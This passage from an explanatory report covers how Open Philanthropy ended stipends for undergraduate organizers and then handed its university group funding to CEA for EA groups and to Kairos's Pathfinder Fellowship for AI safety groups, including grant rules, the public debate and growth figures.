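Rose described the decision as "tough and non-obvious". In the foundation's surveys, organizers it had funded reported that stipends had, on average, made a "substantive" but not enormous difference to their motivation, effectiveness and hours. Some couldn't have organized without the money. However, organizers also reported that people on campus often had a mildly to moderately negative view of the stipends, or that they themselves were reluctant to mention the stipends for fear of how it would look. The organizers'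 own opinions of stipends were mixed.

Rose gave no figures for any of this, including how many people responded or how many hours the stipends added. Respondents also had an obvious reason to tell a funder that its money was useful. Their reports of disapproval are probably more credible because they went against that incentive, although Rose didn't mention any survey of the students who supposedly disapproved.

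A year earlier, Dave had suggested using a survey of this kind to decide the matter. He proposed that the foundation cut the rate if stipends were somewhat helpful and abolish them if they had little or no effect. Rose's summary points towards cutting the rate. Rose didn't discuss lower rates or need-based stipends in the announcement.

Rose framed the choice as one of "spending weirdness points wisely": people will put up with only so much strangeness, so those with unusual views should avoid being unusual in ways that matter less. If organizers have to defend their pay when they first meet a student, they have less time and goodwill left for explaining AI risk. Rose linked to the post by Rosenfeld, who had since joined Open Philanthropy.

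The foundation kept paying for food, events and retreats. Rose acknowledged that these were also unusual at some universities but thought they had a better balance of benefits and costs. Such spending could still cause embarrassment. Scott and Wall-Feng described a Harvard EA retreat, partly funded by Open Philanthropy, at a venue that charged about $5,000 a night. The organizers' feedback form asked participants how uncomfortable the spending had made them.

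Rose's reasoning was a clear change from 2022, when Zabel preferred to explain unconventional choices rather than avoid good ones "out of fear of social censure". Zabel also expected stipends to look more natural in AI safety groups, because people associate AI with the well-paid tech industry and these groups don't imply that they are making the best possible use of money. If Zabel was right, the reputational case for ending stipends was weaker for AI safety groups, but Rose didn't separate the survey results for those groups from the results for EA groups.

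On 21 January 2025, Rose amended the announcement so that graduate students could still receive stipends for organizing groups outside EA, and said that failing to distinguish them from undergraduates had been an oversight. Open Philanthropy repeated the exception on its 2025 programme page. Rose argued that paying graduate students was less unconventional and that their time was worth more on average. The second argument also applies to some undergraduates, particularly those who would have to give up a paid job.

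### Whether the foundation should have compromised

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the forum LessWrong, thought the decision was a mistake. He argued that if stipends were cost-effective, cutting them to look frugal was wasteful, because the same money would do less good. Organizers would also have more trouble explaining themselves. Instead of saying that funders paid them because it was worth it, they would have to say that EA was about cost-effectiveness but that its funder had made an exception because people found the cost-effective option strange. Habryka expected this sort of compromise to lose more respect in the long run than the stipends had.

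Zach Stein-Perlman called the argument circular. Open Philanthropy would be betraying its principles, he argued, only if it believed the change did less good overall, and it evidently believed it did more after counting the effects on reputation. If it had misjudged those effects, that was in his view an ordinary mistake. Habryka objected that the same defence could also justify misdescribing EA's principles to people whenever that led them to act better.

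Stein-Perlman seems right on the narrower point that a funder can count potential members' reactions as a real drawback, especially when the grant is meant to attract members. Habryka's comparison with misleading people also fits poorly here, because Rose published the reasons for the decision, including the evidence that stipends helped.

David T, another commenter, questioned whether stipends were cost-effective. Rose had reported that paid organizers did more, but that doesn't show the extra work was worth the money. An organizer's main job was to interest other people in altruism, and unusually high pay for work that volunteers did at other clubs could make that harder. Habryka conceded that he was inferring the stipends' cost-effectiveness, partly from earlier conversations in which Open Philanthropy staff had rated university groups above most of their other grants. That rating covered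 the groups as a whole, so it doesn't show what the stipends added.

Much of this disagreement is factual and could be tested. To find out whether stipends put students off, a researcher could describe the same group to two random sets of students, mention the organizer's pay to only one set, and compare how many want to attend. Measuring what stipends added to the groups would be harder, because funders chose the paid organizers for their promise. Open Philanthropy could have partly addressed this problem by comparing hours, attendance and members' later careers in undergraduate-run groups before and after they lost stipends at the end of 2024. Groups run by graduate students, who kept their stipends, would have helped account for other changes in those years.

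## How the fellowship closed and who funds the groups now

Open Philanthropy ended the fellowship in two steps. From January 2025, EA groups had to apply to CEA instead. On 22 July 2025, the foundation closed the rest of the programme and passed most of its AI safety groups to Kairos, a new nonprofit that was already mentoring AI safety group organizers.

### Why Open Philanthropy gave up the EA groups

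The team that ran the fellowship had taken on more areas since 2022, and Rose described university groups as "especially energy-intensive" to fund well. Good Ventures also wanted to focus on fewer lines of work that needed less effort. Rose said this was indirectly connected to the closure and stressed that Good Ventures had not decided to stop supporting EA university groups.

Rose also thought CEA knew the groups better. CEA's staff mentored organizers and met them at retreats, so they learned things that an application form doesn't show. Open Philanthropy's staff had much less contact with groups. Rose concluded that Open Philanthropy had been an "okay home" for the programme but wasn't set up to be an excellent one.

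The fellowship had these drawbacks from the start, but CEA had given up its own programmes for established groups in 2022, partly because its team was overstretched. The case for returning the groups to CEA therefore depended on CEA doing better this time. Rose praised the recent work of CEA's groups team, led by McCurdy and Joris Pijpers, but gave no figures.

Rose wrote that the changes didn't reflect a lower opinion of student groups, and Open Philanthropy repeated this when it closed the programme in July.

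### What CEA offers EA groups

Open Philanthropy's expense grants were flexible, so a group could move money from posters to pizza. CEA told organizers in December 2024 that its own grants came with detailed guidelines for each type of expense. The main limits in CEA's *Group Support Grants*, as they stood in 2026, are:

- **Snacks and drinks:** $6 per person per event.
- **Meals:** $20 per person, normally only once or twice a semester.
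- **Rooms:** about $200 per event.
- **Banners and posters for a clubs fair:** about $300.
- **Retreats:** $150 per person for two nights, at most once a semester. CEA is more reluctant to fund these.

These are San Francisco prices, which groups elsewhere adjust for their own cost of living. Grants have no fixed ceiling, but the default is $400–1,500 a year for smaller groups, $1,500–4,500 for medium ones and $4,500–9,000 for larger ones. In January 2025, CEA (2025) gave the usual range as $2,000–8,000.

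Gertler's typical group, which spent about $7,500 a year, could probably keep most of its programme under these rules. At the San Francisco rates, its $3,000 retreat budget would cover 20 people, and its $2,800 for food would buy snacks for 25 people at 18 events. But this would require CEA to treat it as a larger group and approve the retreat. An EA group that wanted to serve dinner every week, as UBC AI Safety did, would need an exception.

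Before paying a group, CEA interviews one of its organizers for 20 to 25 minutes about their knowledge of EA and their instincts for organizing. About three quarters of active lead organizers have passed. Those who fail can try again after six months, but CEA rejects the group's application unless another main organizer applies within two weeks. CEA may take up to seven weeks to award a grant. It asks for one report halfway through the grant period and another at the end. Most groups receive the money in an organizer's personal bank account.

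The first year had one serious interruption. CEA warned in *Important announcement for groups* that it couldn't pay grants in June or July 2025, while it was separating from its parent organization, Effective Ventures. It expected this to mainly affect universities whose terms start around then, including some in Australia, Brazil and India. Payments resumed on 11 August, according to CEA's *Group Support Grants are back*. CEA also ended its separate rapid fund because it found that the fund saved very little time compared with prioritizing an ordinary application.

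### Pay for EA organizers

CEA had taken over funding two full-time university organizers in summer 2024 and was considering whether to fund more. It was also reviewing part-time stipends and hoped to publish its thinking by summer 2025. When an organizer asked whether people who needed part-time pay should try the EA Infrastructure Fund in the meantime, CEA replied that it hadn't yet fully coordinated with other funders and encouraged those people to apply to Open Philanthropy before the deadline.

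CEA's 2026 terms include no general stipend. Its group grants can't pay for anyone's time, and it refers organizers who want a salary to a list of other funders. Its mentoring programme doesn't pay organizers either. In *Organizer Support Program (OSP)*, which covers the autumn 2026 round, CEA asks people to get in touch if the lack of a stipend affects their ability to apply, but it doesn't promise them any money.

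The groups that CEA supports most closely still grew in 2025. CEA reports that at its pilot universities, students finishing an introductory course rose from 113 to 235 and highly engaged members from 36 to 84. If there were still ten pilot universities, they met CEA's target of eight highly engaged members each but reached less than half of its target for course graduates. The larger mentoring programme grew more slowly, from about 650 to 700 course graduates and from about 200 to 275 highly engaged members.

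This is a weak test of whether groups can run without stipends. The pilot universities received extra attention from CEA, and many of Open Philanthropy's last stipends ran until the academic year ended in 2025. Groups that closed because their only organizer needed a paid job might not appear in the figures.

### Why the AI safety groups went to Kairos

In December 2024, Rose said that AI safety groups would stay with Open Philanthropy. The foundation already preferred to move small grants elsewhere, but no other organization was clearly suited to funding these groups. By July 2025, it thought Kairos had a strong team and a good record of supporting organizers, and could give them more active help than the foundation had.

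Kairos had started only in mid-2024, to house two existing programmes. One was the Fieldbuilder Support Program, which Kairos described as a mentorship programme that had recently split off from CEA's groups team. The other, SPAR, pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with experienced ones for part-time projects. Both EA and AI safety groups therefore ended up with funders whose mentoring work had begun at CEA.

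Longterm Wiki's *Kairos — General Support* records a $195,000 grant from Open Philanthropy to Kairos in June 2025, a month before the handover. The grant was for general support, so it doesn't show how much Kairos had available for groups.

Organizers had little notice, because Open Philanthropy closed the fellowship on the day it announced the change, and the first deadline for the Pathfinder Fellowship, Kairos's replacement program, was 15 days later. Kairos tried to reassure organizers that groups would receive similar amounts and that the bar for acceptance would be about the same.

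### How Pathfinder works

Each organizer applies individually, even if others from the same group also apply. Kairos' *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!* estimates that the form takes about an hour, including recorded answers to two short questions. Kairos makes most decisions without a call. For autumn 2026, it set a deadline of 28 July, promised decisions by 3 August and scheduled the opening event for 7 August. Open Philanthropy had aimed to decide within six weeks.

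A new group gets $500 to start with. Kairos matches each fellow with a mentor, who has typically organized a university group for at least a year. Under the mentor terms in Kairos' *Pathfinder Fellowship*, the pair have three weekly one-hour calls and then talk less often. The mentor helps the fellow draft a budget, and Kairos bases the group's longer-term funding on that budget.

For most groups, the organizer gets this money on a payment card with a spending cap, not in a bank account. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit, acts as these groups' fiscal sponsor, meaning it takes legal responsibility for their money because they aren't legal entities. Kairos expected this arrangement to simplify organizers' taxes and make spending easier to track. It also gives the funder more control than Open Philanthropy had after paying out a lump sum. The few groups with their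 own legal entity receive grants.

Kairos gives undergraduates no stipend, but it pays some graduate students for their time. At the launch it hadn't decided how to pay them. It said BERI might hire them as contractors or employees, whereas the fellowship's organizers were neither. On its form for spring 2026, Kairos asked how many graduate students would spend at least 15 hours a week on organizing. That may be the threshold for a stipend, though Kairos didn't say so on the form.

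Experienced organizers can apply for Pathfinder Support Grants without a mentor. The grants cover a group's general budget or add to it for something specific, such as a hackathon. According to Kairos' *Pathfinder Support Grants*, applicants usually need to have been through Pathfinder or its predecessor, and they hear back within a month. For spring 2026, however, Kairos' *Apply for a Pathfinder Support Grant* gave 2 February as the date by which applications submitted by 23 November were expected to be processed, ten weeks later.

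| | Open Philanthropy's fellowship | Pathfinder |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Students and non-students; EA groups only until the end of 2024 | Students running AI safety or AI policy groups |
| Pay | Part-time and full-time stipends; none for new undergraduate applicants from 2025 | Stipends for some graduate students |
| Group expenses | Commonly $2,000–40,000 a year; $2,000–10,000 in 2025 | $500 to start, then funding based on a budget |
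| Mentorship | None | Regular calls with an experienced organizer |
| How money is paid | Grant, with stipends generally paid as a lump sum | Capped card, or a grant if the group is a legal entity |

Pathfinder doesn't directly replace the fellowship's grants to individual non-students who organized full-time. Open Philanthropy suggested that organizations with full-time staff use its general application form, but that doesn't help a recent graduate who wants to spend a year building a group alone. Kairos has since said it wants to fund regional organizers who each serve several groups.

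### Pathfinder's growth

Kairos' *Accelerating AI safety talent at scale* reports 65 fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries in the autumn 2025 round. By mid-2026, Kairos reported that it had gone from 15 organizers a semester to more than 100.

Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy was by then called, had also committed $50 million to Kairos over two years. That is more than eight times what the fellowship had recommended to its members by April 2024, but the money also pays for SPAR, workshops, a residency for people who aren't researchers and a planned incubator for new organizations. Kairos didn't say how much would go to university groups. Still, it said it was "doubling down" on AI safety groups, so the commitment makes it easier to believe the foundation's assurance that it hadn't lost faith in them, but it isn't evidence of the foundation's view of EA groups.

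Kairos grew from three staff in January 2026 to 12 by the time of the announcement, and it was hiring its first team dedicated to groups. The team will fund regional organizers, start groups at more top universities, and set up residences where organizers can learn from one another.

Part of the reason for this expansion is that Kairos thinks students now move into useful work much faster. It once estimated that its most promising participants (perhaps the top 30% in Pathfinder's case) took one to three years to have an impact, and now estimates five to nine months. Kairos attributes the change mainly to a greater sense of urgency, and notes that some people have dropped out of university to work on AI safety. Those students also take on more personal risk.

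Kairos also identified about 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after attending its programmes. It used an AI agent to search and checked each person by hand. Kairos calls the figure conservative and believes it deserves much of the credit for many of these moves, but the count combines Pathfinder's fellows with SPAR's researchers.

One reader of the announcement worried that Kairos was pursuing too many new directions at once. Another asked whether people trained in AI safety might end up helping AI companies move faster.

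A university organizer familiar with Kairos's programmes replied that Kairos screens for applicants who care about making AI go well. Even if Kairos accidentally trained one capabilities researcher, who makes AI more powerful, for every safety researcher, the organizer thought this would probably still be worthwhile because safety is more neglected, and believed the real ratio was much better. The commenter was not persuaded, and asked whether training equal numbers of both would speed up or slow down AI progress in a field with nine capabilities researchers for every safety researcher. The two were partly talking about different things. In a field of 90 capabilities researchers and 10 safety researchers, adding one of each increases safety staff by 10% and capabilities staff by about 1%. That improves the balance, but it may also speed up AI progress slightly, which was what the commenter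 feared. Whether the trade is good depends on how much the extra safety work reduces the danger, which can't be determined from the number of researchers alone.

### Groups on other subjects

In December 2024, Saul Munn asked what would happen to groups on forecasting, biosecurity and rationality, which had also been eligible for the fellowship. Pijpers replied for CEA that, as he understood the announcement, these groups would be treated like AI safety groups. That fits Rose's statement that the fellowship would stay open to "other types of university groups", so they could still apply for expenses, but not for new undergraduate stipends.

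That lasted less than seven months. When the programme closed, Open Philanthropy directed EA groups to CEA and AI safety groups to Kairos, but named no new funder for other groups. Pathfinder accepts only groups on AI safety or AI policy, and CEA's grants exclude groups devoted to a single cause, so independent forecasting and biosecurity clubs were left without a funder.

Such a club could run its activities as a project within an EA group, which CEA will fund. That might suit a biosecurity reading group at a university with an active EA society, but it would be less useful to students who want nothing to do with EA, some of whom the fellowship had hoped to reach. Kairos also plans workshops for people interested in biosecurity, but these train individuals and don't pay for a club's rooms or food. This funding gap probably affected only a few groups, since the vast majority of the fellowship's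 money outside EA had gone to AI safety.
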